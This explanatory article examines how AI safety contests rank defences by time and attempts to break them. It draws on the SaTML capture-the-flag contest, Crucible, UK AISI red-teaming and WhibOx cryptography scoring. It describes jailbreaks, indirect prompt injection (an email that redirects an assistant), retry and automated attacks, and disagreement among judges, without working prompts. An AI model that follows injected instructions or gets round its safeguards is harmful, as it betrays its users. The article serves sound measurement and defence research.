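# Ranking AI Defences by Time to Break and Number of Attempts

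## What does it mean to rank a defence by how hard it is to break?

Developers of AI systems add safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests, filtering the questions and answers, and instructing it to keep certain information to itself. Other people try to get past these safeguards, some of them in organised contests. An organiser puts one or more protected systems online, invites the public or a chosen group to break them, and publishes the results. Some organisers rank the systems, putting first the one that survived longest, withstood the most attempts or cost the most to defeat. A bank that needs a chatbot for its customers would like to treat such a list as a ranking of safety. Whether it can do so depends on what the organiser counted, who attacked the systems and for how long.

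### Attacks, attackers and defences

A defence here is whatever the attackers try to break and the organiser ranks. It may be a bare model (the trained program that turns a prompt into an answer), a filter, a system prompt, or a complete product that combines all of these. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a system prompt as application-specific instructions that a developer or designer supplies to the model, usually before the user's own words. The definition of a defence has to be broad because an easily broken model can sit behind a filter that is hard to break, and a contest that exposes the two together measures the combination.

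Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaking and prompt injection. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make a system produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. Here the user is the attacker. Prompt injection exploits the way many applications combine trusted text, such as the designer's instructions, with untrusted text and give both to the model together. NIST calls the injection direct when the attacker supplies the text as a user of the system, and indirect when the attacker plants it in an outside resource that the system will read, such as a web page. In the indirect case, the user may be the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and a stranger's message in the inbox redirects the assistant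 to another task.

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for such weaknesses, usually with the owner's consent and often for pay. Some red teamers look for a single bad answer. Others want a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies leads red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project would need. Two testers can therefore both report breaking the same model and mean very different things.

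### How attacks become a leaderboard

A challenge is a contest or test in which attackers try to break one or more defences under stated rules. The most important rule is the condition for success. In a capture-the-flag contest, a format AI researchers borrowed from computer security, the organiser may hide a secret string in the system prompt. An attacker succeeds by submitting that string, so there is no dispute about the result. When the goal is to get the model to produce harmful content, a person or another AI model has to judge whether the answer was harmful enough.

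Each scored try is an attempt, and an attempt that meets the condition is a break. The organiser's software logs who made each attempt, which defence they attacked, when, and the result. The organiser can use this log to compute two figures for each defence. Time-to-break is the time from when attackers gain access until the first break, and attempts-to-break is the number of attempts up to and including that break. Sorting the defences by either figure produces a leaderboard.

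Sorting the same log by attacker produces a different ranking. Many challenges are run to find talented red teamers or collect examples of attacks, so they give people points and prizes for each break, perhaps with more for being first. Their leaderboards rank attackers by skill. An attacker can sensibly climb such a leaderboard by breaking a dozen weak systems and never trying the strong one, but this leaves the strong system almost untested. Ranking defences requires sustained attacks on every system, especially those that have not been broken. The same data can still be used for both purposes. The UK institute and the company Grey Swan AI ran a competition in which people attacked models in various situations, and Davies used the results to compare how robust the models were.

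A few challenges are designed to rank both attacks and defences. In a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference, an academic meeting on secure machine learning, teams built defences to protect a secret and then attacked one another's. The contest ranked defences by how few attackers broke them, and attacks by how many secrets they extracted in how few attempts (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*).

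A ranking of defences, unlike a ranking of attackers, has to account for usefulness, because a chatbot that refused every message would never leak anything and would win. Debenedetti and colleagues make this point about their own contest, in which each defence first had to pass a test of usefulness on ordinary prompts. Teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 passed.

### Why a yes or no says so little

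Reporting only whether anybody broke a defence does little to rank defences for current AI systems, because the answer is nearly always yes. Attackers broke all 44 defences in the SaTML contest at least once, although only about 4% of the 137,063 recorded chats ended with a correct secret. Davies says that his team has broken every model it has tried.

Repeated attempts can break even a defence that stops most attacks. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one break in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A contest with a few hundred entrants would very likely break such a defence in an afternoon. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which speeds up a break, but they also copy each other's dead ends, which delays it. More attempts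 still make a break more likely. In prompt injection, for example, attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

A verdict of "not broken" is hardly safer to rely on, because it may only mean that nobody tried hard. Researchers often test a new defence with a fixed set of old attacks rather than with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks against 12 recent defences originally reported to have near-zero failure rates. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

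A yes-or-no verdict also hides progress. The second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection declined over the course of 2025, while the 2026 report still calls modern systems persistently vulnerable. Both can be right, because a system can become harder to break and still be breakable, which a measure of effort would show. For example, Davies describes two models, released six months apart, that would receive the same verdict because his team broke both. The older took about 10 minutes to break, and the newer took more than seven hours.

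The usual remedy is to report an attack success rate (ASR), here the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, but this can hide differences in how much effort the attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models, one that complies at once and one that resists nine attempts and gives way on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both score 100%. They found something similar when they ran one automated attack against small and large versions of the same model, allowing ten queries per request. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest version and 97% against the largest. But to succeed on half of the requests, it needed about 15.5 trillion computer operations per request against the small model and 38.9 trillion against the large one, two and a half times as many.

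### The work factor

Computer security met this problem decades ago, since most locks open for someone with enough time. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described the principle of the work factor: compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a password of four letters. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, would need some 53 days without sleep to try them all, and the password might do. With a computer that tries a million a second, the same attacker finishes in under half a second. (The ten seconds are an assumption for illustration. The million a second is theirs.)

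Cryptographers measure how hard an algorithm is to break on a scale called *security strength*. As NIST defines it, a strength of *S* bits means that breaking the algorithm takes roughly 2^*S* basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so moving from 112 to 128 bits multiplies it by 65,536. NIST no longer considers 80 bits secure enough. Breaking an 80-bit algorithm still takes the same number of operations, but attackers can now perform more of them. A ranking should include only the amount of work, not the judgement of whether that amount is enough.

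Ehghaghi and colleagues want AI safety to adopt the same outlook. They argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it is worth to the attacker, and that defenders should aim to raise that cost enough to deter realistic attackers, not to achieve perfect robustness. This aim is reasonable when attackers want money. It is less so when one success could do enormous harm, because a determined attacker may then be willing to spend almost any amount. Attacks also become easier to repeat once someone has published them. A universal jailbreak may take hours to find, but anyone who later reads it online can use it in minutes. Davies's team broke the older of his two models in 10 minutes with a public attack that it already knew.

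A larger obstacle is that nobody can calculate the work factor of an AI defence by counting possibilities, as one can for a password. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem for computer systems in general. They wrote that many protections can be defeated only by indirect strategies, such as searching for an error in the implementation, and that it is very hard to estimate reliably how long such a search will take. Looking for a jailbreak is a search of this kind. No list exists of all possible prompts with the successful ones marked, so the number of attempts needed cannot be calculated in advance.

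The remaining option is to let real attackers try to break the defence and record how much effort or time passes before one succeeds, which is the case for using public challenges as a measurement. The result, however, depends on the attackers as well as the defence. A definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, adapted from a US government glossary, makes this explicit by calling the work factor an estimate of the effort or time that an adversary "with specified expertise and resources" needs to overcome a protective measure. Contests seldom specify either, and their organisers get whoever turns up. A defence that survives a month of attacks by amateurs may last an hour against a specialist.

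How hard a defence is to break depends on the attacker's goal as well as the attacker. Davies reports that his team took around five hours to break one model for biological misuse but around 10 minutes to break the same model for other harmful requests, because its developer had focused on protecting against a narrow set of dangers. A difficulty rating therefore needs to specify both who is attacking and what they want the model to do. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

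### An invented scoreboard

A made-up contest is easier to reason about than real ones, which differ in many ways at once. This one runs for 30 days and has six defences, A to F. A, B, C and F enter at the start, E joins on day 10 and D joins on day 20. Attackers may target any open defence, and a defence leaves the contest the first time it is broken. "Days exposed" are counted from each defence's entry, so E, which entered on day 10 and lasted 15 days, was broken on day 25 of the contest.

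| Defence | Entered | Result | Days exposed | Attempts faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Broke | 2 | 400 |
| B | Day 0 | Broke | 12 | 300 |
| C | Day 0 | Unbroken | 30 | 5,000 |
| D | Day 20 | Unbroken | 10 | 60 |
| E | Day 10 | Broke | 15 | 3,000 |
| F | Day 0 | Broke | 6 | 900 |

From strongest to weakest, the four broken defences rank E, B, F, A by days and E, F, A, B by attempts. B drops from second to last because, although it lasted six times as long as A, attackers made only about 25 attempts a day on it, compared with 200 a day on A. B may have looked too hard to break, or few attackers may have noticed it. The table doesn't show which, and a leaderboard that listed only days would hide the difference in attempts.

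C and D are both unbroken, but a tie for first place would hide how much more C was tested. C withstood 5,000 attempts over the full month, more than any other entry faced, while D withstood 60. Every defence on this board was still unbroken after 60 attempts, including B, which fell after 300. D's record is what we would expect from either a very strong defence or a weak one that arrived late and attracted little interest.

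Statisticians call the records of C and D *censored* because observation ended with both defences unbroken. The organiser therefore knows only a lower limit on each defence's time-to-break, which is 30 days for C and 10 days for D. Because D entered on day 20, its limit could not have been higher however good the defence was.

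## What should be counted, and when does the clock start and stop?

D entered late and faced only 60 attempts. The organiser can place it second, fourth or last on the invented scoreboard without changing any entry in the log.

| Sorting rule | Order, strongest first | D's place |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken entries first, then days | C, D, E, B, F, A | Second |
| Days exposed | C, E, B, D, F, A | Fourth |
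| Attempts faced | C, E, F, A, B, D | Last |

Listing unbroken entries first puts D ahead of E, which took 3,000 attempts to break. The other two rules differ only in the unit they use to measure exposure. An organiser could also count the hours attackers worked or the number of people who tried, and either would probably produce another ranking.

### Calendar days

Days are the easiest unit to record, and they are useful to an owner who wants to know how long a product will last after release. But a day without attacks counts as much as a day with a thousand attempts. If attackers had tried to break B at the same rate as A, its 300 attempts would have taken a day and a half instead of 12 days, and B would have ranked below A.

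The organiser must also decide when the clock starts. On the scoreboard, it starts when each defence enters. If it started for everyone on opening day, D would have 30 days, the same as C, even though nobody could attack D for the first 20. That rule would reward entering late. Starting the clock at the first attempt would exclude idle days before that attempt, but not later ones. The clock should stop when the attacker sends the winning attempt, even if judges need a week to confirm it, so that slow judging doesn't add to a defence's time.

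### The case for counting effort

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring the effort attackers put in instead of elapsed time. They borrowed their approach from reliability engineering, which studies how long a device will run without failing. Engineers choose a measure of time that reflects the load on the device. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they may count how many times the reactor needs it, and for software they usually count the time the program spends running. The load on a security system comes from its attackers, and a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely.

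They count money, time, and the attacker's experience and ability as effort, along with work the defender doesn't see, such as practising on another system before touching the target. They give bribery as an example of an attack in which time hardly matters, because the attacker offers the bribe in an instant and the chance of success depends on its size.

They then separated two questions that a count of days combines. The first is how likely a system is to survive a given amount of effort, which they write as *R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*), where *E* is the effort needed for the next breach. The second is how quickly attackers spend effort, which depends on the system's surroundings. An owner who wants to know whether a chatbot will last a year needs to answer both, but ranking defences requires only the first. B's 12 days may be due more to how quickly attackers spent effort than to how much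 effort B could survive.

Effort has no natural unit. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists education, skill, experience, computer time, time online and hours of labour among its likely components, and there is no obvious way to convert between a year's experience and an hour of computing. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments that investigated the problems of measuring effort and reward.

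Some hours of an attacker's labour test a defence more than others. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from staged intrusions to suggest that an attacker first learns, then tries standard attacks, then invents new ones. They expected few breaches in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that appears when the chance of a breach in the next hour (the hazard) stays the same however long the attacker has already worked. If they are right, beginners in a contest can spend thousands of hours on a defence and hardly test it.

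### Working hours, and what automation does to them

Working hours are still the closest simple substitute for effort, and they exclude the nights and weekends that calendar time includes. They don't account for differences in skill, which rankings based on expert hours or money are meant to correct. They are also hard to measure, because a contest's server records when messages arrive but not how long people spend thinking between them.

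Crucible is a public site where people attack AI systems to extract hidden strings. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on its 30 language-model challenges by 1,674 people over 400 days. They timed each solution from a person's first submission to the successful one, including breaks. If someone tried once in the evening and succeeded the next morning, the whole night counted towards their time. For other purposes, they divided the log into sessions, starting a new one whenever a person paused for more than five minutes. Adding up the session lengths instead would exclude the night, but it would also exclude most of the work of someone who thinks for six minutes before every message.

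On the challenge whatistheflag4, successful attacks by hand were faster than automated ones by median time but slower by mean time. The medians were 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes automated, while the means were 321.4 hours and 0.6 hours. A few people who gave up and came back weeks later would be enough to raise the mean for attacks by hand this much. The median describes the typical solver better, but it covers only those who succeeded, and fewer than half did on this challenge.

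Attempts avoid these problems because software can count them exactly. They are a good measure of how much effort has gone into attacking a defence, as long as each attempt takes about the same effort. Automation makes that effort unequal. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8.0 in a manual one. The automated figure is doubtful, because they classed 868 sessions as automated, which would imply some 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in their data. If the manual figure is right, the remaining attempts average about 72 per automated session, still nine times as many as in a manual one.

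In one session they describe, the attack succeeded on attempt 614. They classed sessions as automated above 40 attempts a minute, and at that rate 614 attempts take about 15 minutes. A script running at the same rate could have made all 3,000 attempts on E in 75 minutes, while a person might have spent weeks typing the 900 on F. Sorting the scoreboard by attempts would put E well ahead of F however the attempts were made.

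Automated attacks on Crucible were also more successful, solving the challenge in 69.5% of cases against 47.6% for purely manual ones. These rates don't reliably show which method is better because, as Mulla and colleagues point out, people seldom write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation tends to be used on the harder ones. Organisers can at least report manual and automated attempts separately, so that readers don't mistake a large number of quick automated messages for a prolonged attack.

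### Counting attackers

Counting attackers instead of attempts removes much of the distortion, because a script that makes 3,000 attempts still counts as one attacker. The SaTML contest did this when it ranked defences by how few attackers broke them. A head count also gives some idea of how many different people have examined a defence, though one person with ten accounts would count ten times. It doesn't measure how hard they tried. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts in the log, yet each would count once. The choice of unit also affects which challenge appears to have been tested harder. The challenge extractor attracted the most people, 831, while brig1 attracted 311 but received about a quarter of all attempts.

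Littlewood and colleagues showed that a thousand attempts by one person are equivalent to ten each by a hundred people if every unit of effort has the same independent chance of success, whoever makes it. A system then survives with probability exp(−λΣ*e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the effort of attacker *i* and λ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort. This probability depends only on the total effort, however it is divided among attackers.

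They called this assumption very naive. People tend to try their most promising ideas first, which makes the first attempts of a hundred people more dangerous than the last thousand attempts of one person. But the hundred may all start with the same few ideas, and their first attempts won't break a defence that can only be broken after weeks of study. It also matters whether attackers share what they learn. An attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords has not broken in, but could sell that knowledge to someone who then would. Littlewood and colleagues left the question to experiment. Until someone settles it, the number of attackers is most useful alongside the number of attempts each of them made.

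### What is one attempt?

Suppose an attacker holds 20 conversations of 15 messages each and submits three guesses at the secret. A contest could record 300 attempts, 20 or three, depending on whether it counts messages, conversations or guesses. Crucible's figures count queries, and the SaTML figures given earlier count chats. Counting messages makes a defence look stronger if it keeps attackers talking, and counting conversations ignores how long each one lasted. Either unit can work within one contest, but attempts-to-break figures from contests that use different units are not comparable.

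Asking again has to count as an attempt, even if the attacker changes nothing. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, with no attack applied. None succeeded when the model answered each request once, but when it answered each one 100 times, an AI judge found at least one success for half of them.

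Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that such retries can rival elaborate attacks. They took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% in the original study, with about 50 tries and a somewhat different judge. They also examined a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score counted the best of 392 answers per request, while the second counted a single answer.

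The attack success rate after one attempt per goal is a poor guide to how long a defence will last, because two defences with the same rate after one attempt can have very different rates after 50. Suppose every goal on one defence has a 1% chance of success per attempt, while on another, one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. Both have an expected success rate of 1% after one attempt at each goal. After 50 attempts at each, the first defence's expected rate is 39.5% and the second's is still 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the general rule that, with many attempts, how fast the success rate climbs depends on how many goals have a chance of success close to zero.

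The arrangement of attempts matters as well as their number. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. One, called DeepInception, got a single answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. The other, which rewrites the request repeatedly, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When they gave DeepInception five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. This reversal concerns attacks, not defences, and it comes from single runs in which the numbers of searches and answers changed together. Even so, a defence tested with only one of these attacks would have looked much stronger or weaker depending on how many searches or answers the attack was allowed.

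Most success rates count a goal as broken if any attempt succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs only one good answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the opposite rule, under which every attempt must succeed. This rule suits someone who wants an attack that works every time, but it makes a defence look stronger as the number of attempts grows. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a compromise that gives full credit for success on the first query and progressively less for each further query. This recovers some of the information about effort that an ordinary success rate discards, though the size of the discount needs to be justified.

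### What is a break, and who decides?

An organiser must first say which goals count. If attackers may choose among several, they will find the least protected, and the defence will be scored on that one. Some goals are also not worth defending. Among the 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. If answers to the other nine counted as breaks, a model might rank lower for giving helpful answers.

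The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three open models and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, followed written instructions to check whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. One attack, which used languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, had a mean success rate of 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. It ranked first of the eight by the first two judges and last by the third. Of the 50 Vicuna answers that the researchers inspected, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help with the request.

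The third judge was less strict than the classifier on DeepInception, finding it successful in 37.3% of cases where the classifier found no successes. Averaged over the eight attacks, the three models keep the same order under every judge, with Llama 2 the most resistant and Vicuna the least. But for an attack called PAIR, the order depends on the judge. Llama 2 is the weakest of the three according to the classifier, with 60% of requests broken, and the strongest according to the language model, with 8%. The same language model also helped to steer that attack, so it is hardly an independent judge. A contest that used one attack and one judge could therefore have ranked Llama 2 first or last.

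Human checks can show which automated judge to trust. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind audit of 500 answers in which people found only 14% of the breaks flagged by one judge harmful, against 79% for another. But checking a judge's overall accuracy is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers break half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if it catches 76% of real breaks and falsely flags 16% of failed attacks on the first, but catches 90% and falsely flags 30% on the second.

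A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as breaks will report a break for 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no attempt succeeds. If a run ends at the first reported break, a perfect defence will last 100 attempts on average with this judge. A judge that misses half of all real breaks roughly doubles a defence's attempts-to-break. Contests that hide a secret string largely avoid both errors.

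People also disagree about harmful content. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's early reasoning models became harder to break when they used more computation to think before answering. This usually helped where the rules were clear, but it seemed to make little difference against an automated attacker on requests for help with misuse. The researchers blamed the grader, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and the grader still recorded a break when the model gave an answer that its policy allowed.

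### Finding a break or reusing one

The same OpenAI study shows that two sensible counts can give conflicting results even when people carry out and judge the attacks. Forty red teamers attacked o1-preview, a long-outdated model, at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers recorded the average number of attempts per success, then tried each successful prompt on the other four levels.

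| Level of thinking | Average attempts per success | Success of prompts found at other levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most) | 22.6 | 19% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 21% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% |
| 1 (least) | 11.0 | 36% |

Level 2 is second best by attempts and second worst by resistance to borrowed prompts. The gaps among levels 2, 3 and 4 in the first column are small for averages based on 20 successes each, so chance may explain that part of the disagreement. The second column is also flawed, because no two levels were tested on the same set of prompts. Each was tested on the 80 found at the other four, so the prompts that had beaten level 5 were used against level 1 but not against level 5 itself.

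The two columns also measure different dangers. The first reflects the work of finding a new break, and the second reflects what happens when an attacker reuses one that worked elsewhere. An owner whose attackers mostly copy published jailbreaks should care more about the second. A contest that stops the clock at the first break and lets attackers bring any prompts records some mixture of the two.

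## How have contests scored defences by survival time?

WhibOx, a series of white-box cryptography contests, ranked defences by survival time in all four of its editions (2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024). Designers post programs that contain a secret key, and attackers try to extract the key. White-box cryptography is the attempt to hide a key in a program so that even someone who can read the code and watch it run cannot recover the key. Companies want it mostly for copy protection and mobile payments, where the attacker may own the device running the program.

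*How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) notes that no white-box design has a proof of security and that general-purpose attacks work on the practical ones. Some companies responded by building their own designs and keeping the methods secret, according to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017). The contest let designers test such programs against skilled attackers without giving their own names or explaining how the programs worked.

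The WhibOx organisers had little choice but to score programs by how long they survived. They published each program for anyone to download, so attackers worked on their own computers, where nobody could count their attempts or hours. A chatbot in a contest, by contrast, usually runs on a server that can log every message. The WhibOx organisers knew only when a designer posted a program and when somebody submitted the right key. The server verified each break by checking the submitted key against stored pairs of inputs and outputs.

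### Strawberries and bananas

Designers earned "strawberry" points. Under the 2017 rules, a program started at 0, earned 1 point after 24 hours, 2 more after 48 hours, and so on, with *n* more after *n* full days. Its total after *n* days was 1 + 2 + … + *n*, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 6 points after three days and 55 after ten.

When someone broke a program, its score fell about as fast as it had risen. If the program had survived *n* days, WhibOx took off 1 point at once, *n* points a day later, *n* − 1 the day after that, and so on down to zero. The prize went to the program with the highest peak score, so the fall did not hurt the designer's chances. Attackers earned "banana" points equal to the program's score at the moment they broke it. The first person to break a ten-day program earned 55, anyone else who broke it that day earned 54, and anyone who broke it the next day earned 44.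 On the final scoreboard one attacker had 15 points and three had 14, as would happen if all four broke the same five-day program within a day of each other.

An attacker's total was the most points they had earned from a single break. The two cryptographers who entered as cryptolux were the first to break three of the top five programs, worth 78, 66 and 36 points, and they finished with 78 rather than the sum of 180. Under this "max rule", attackers have no incentive to collect easy breaks, because they can only raise their total by breaking a program that has lasted longer. In 2021, for example, the attacker with the most breaks, 92, came third with 1.51 points, while the winning team had 85 breaks and 20.39 points. But under the rule, an attacker who has found a key can gain by waiting to submit it.

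### The first contest

Goubin and colleagues list the five programs that lasted longest in 2017.

| Designer | Full days | Points | Number of breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cryptolux | 28 | 406 | 1 |
| grothendieck | 12 | 78 | 1 |
| sebastien-riou | 11 | 66 | 3 |
| chaes | 10 | 55 | 2 |
| team4 | 8 | 36 | 2 |

The winner survived 2.3 times as long as the runner-up and scored 5.2 times as many points. Ranking by points or by full days gives the same order, so the formula changes only the gaps. A reader who treats points as a measure of strength will therefore think the winner's lead is larger than it was in days. There is some case for making later days worth more, since attackers have had longer to study the program by then, but nothing about attacks implies that the 28th day is 28 times as hard to survive as the first.

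The winner's 28 days also depended heavily on one team, team_cryptoexperts, which was the only one to break the program. Two of its four members, Pascal Paillier and Matthieu Rivain, were also on the organising committee. If the team had not taken part, the same program would apparently have been unbroken at the close and scored higher.

Attackers broke all 94 entries, and 86% lasted less than a day and so earned nothing. Some were not serious attempts. Treff (2019), in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, counted 14 that were the standard reference program and another 19 of one type from a single designer. Excluding these 33 lowers the share that lasted less than a day only slightly, to 79% (48 of 61).

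Automation explains some of these short times. Teuwen (2019), who took part, described a script that watched the website and tried standard attacks on new entries, and he was surprised by how many it broke. Treff later found that two standard automated attacks were enough to break 57 of the 94 programs. For these weak programs, time-to-break may depend mainly on how often a script checked for new entries. Survival time reflected much human effort only for the programs that withstood the scripts.

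The closing date also limited what a late entry could score. Designers could post programs until the end of 31 August, and attacks ended at noon on 24 September. A program posted at the last minute could complete only 23 days and earn 276 points, even if nobody broke it, so it would have ranked below the winner, which was broken. One posted at the opening could have completed 132 days and earned 8,778 points. D had the same disadvantage on the invented scoreboard. The disadvantage did not affect first place in 2017, because every entry was broken.

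### Minutes, efficiency and carrots

In the 2017 edition, a program that lasted 23 hours and one that lasted five minutes both scored 0, so 81 entries tied for last place. The 2019 edition measured time to the minute, which let the organisers separate such entries. In 2024, for example, the tenth-placed designer scored 0.0009, which under that year's formula means the program lasted less than 45 minutes.

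A larger change was to give efficient programs more points. WhibOx's *Competition Rules* for 2019 set the score at

points = *p* × *t*²,

where *t* is the survival time in days and *p* is an efficiency score. To calculate *p*, the organisers measured the program's running time, size and memory use, each as a fraction of the permitted maximum (one second, 20 MB and 20 MB):

*p* = log₂(2 / (*f*_time × *f*_size × *f*_memory)).

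A program at all three limits has *p* = 1, and halving any of the three adds 1 to *p*. A program at half of every limit therefore has *p* = 4. It earns as many points in a given time as a program at the limits earns in twice that time. If F on the invented scoreboard were that efficient and B were at the limits, F's six days and B's twelve would each be worth 144 points.

The change addressed a weakness in the first contest. Treff observed that padding a program with dummy operations helped in the contest but was undesirable in a real product, and the 2017 winner's code took up about 28 MB. An efficiency score discourages designers from winning with something too slow or bulky to use. The SaTML contest's usefulness test similarly kept out chatbots that refused everything, but it was a pass mark, so the ranking stayed in a single unit. Multiplying survival by efficiency gives a score from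 which neither can be recovered. The 2019 winner's 3,308.28 points could have come from 57.5 days for a program at the limits, or 20.5 days for one with *p* of about 7.9.

The organisers also tried "carrot" points, which grew at half the rate of strawberries until an attacker decrypted one chosen message, which might be possible without finding the key. Every such decryption followed a complete break, so the carrots added little information, and the 2024 rules omit them. The deadline for posting programs remained, but it moved from about 24 days before attacks closed to about 20.

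### How long the programs lasted

WhibOx has not published survival times in the same form for every edition, but the scores put an upper limit on them. Since *p* is never below 1, no program can have lasted longer than the square root of the winning score. The table assumes that the 2021 edition used the same formula as the 2019 and 2024 editions.

| Edition | Entries | Breaks | Longest survival | Unbroken at the close |
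|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 94 | 877 | 28 full days | 0 |
| 2019 | 27 | 124 | Between 20.5 and 57.5 days | 3 |
| 2021 | 97 | At least 527 | At most 4.5 days | 0 |
| 2024 | At least 46 | At least 175 | At most 15 days | 0 |

The 2019 contest was the only one in which any program outlasted the attackers. WhibOx (2019) reported many submissions just before the deadline and three programs still unbroken at the end. The scoreboards on WhibOx (2019) show that the winner was among them, since the first person to break it would have earned its 3,308.28 points and the best attacker had only 728.22. The winner survived for at least 20.5 days, the time between the posting deadline and the close of the contest. An unbroken program from 2019 may therefore have survived for less time than the broken winner of 2017. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) broke all three after the contest.

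In 2021 the organisers changed the task from encrypting data to producing digital signatures, and the programs did much worse. Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, reports that attackers broke all 97 programs. The ten attackers listed by WhibOx (2021) made 527 breaks in total, and the winning program scored only 20.39.

Designers did better with the same task in 2024, when the top score was 224.03. The scoreboards from WhibOx (2024) do not give the number of entries, but one team made 46 breaks, presumably of different programs. The top score implies that no program survived, because under WhibOx's *Competition Rules* for that year, an unbroken program would have earned at least 576 points even if it was posted at the deadline, 24 days before the close.

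The two best designers of 2024 were also the two best attackers. A team from the security company IDEMIA scored 224.03 for its program, and a team of mostly staff from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security scored 160.15. Each team's score in the attackers' contest exactly matched the other team's score for its program, so each had evidently broken the other's program. As in 2017, how long the top program survived depended on whether a few specialists entered and when they succeeded. The rise in the winning score from 20.39 to 224.03 would mean that the 2024 winner survived 3.3 times as long if the two winning programs were equally efficient and faced equal pressure, but there is no evidence that these conditions held.

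Calendar time does have one advantage for these programs. Treff describes an industry view that a program is secure enough if attackers need more than some number of days to break it and the owner replaces it before then. Such an owner can use survival time in days, but not points weighted by efficiency, to decide when to issue the next version, provided that the contest's attackers resemble the real ones.

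### A prize for lasting 90 days

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would give half of its prize money to the first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days, and the other half to attackers. The defences were image classifiers, programs that had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle and could abstain if unsure. A single confident mistake on an unambiguous picture would break a defence.

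The 90 days would start when a defence was "staked", meaning that there was a small cash prize for breaking it, not when the team submitted it. A review board would choose promising defences to stake. Any team could also stake its own defence and get the money back if nobody broke it. Staking would partly solve the problem of idle days, because attackers would have a reason to try every defence being timed. How hard they tried would still depend on the size of the prize.

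Before its 90 days began, each defence also had to pass an entry test. It could abstain on no more than 20% of a private set of ordinary images and had to label the rest correctly, which ruled out a classifier that always abstained. It also had to withstand every attack already submitted. Later entrants would therefore face a harder test, and two defences that both lasted 90 days would have withstood different sets of attacks.

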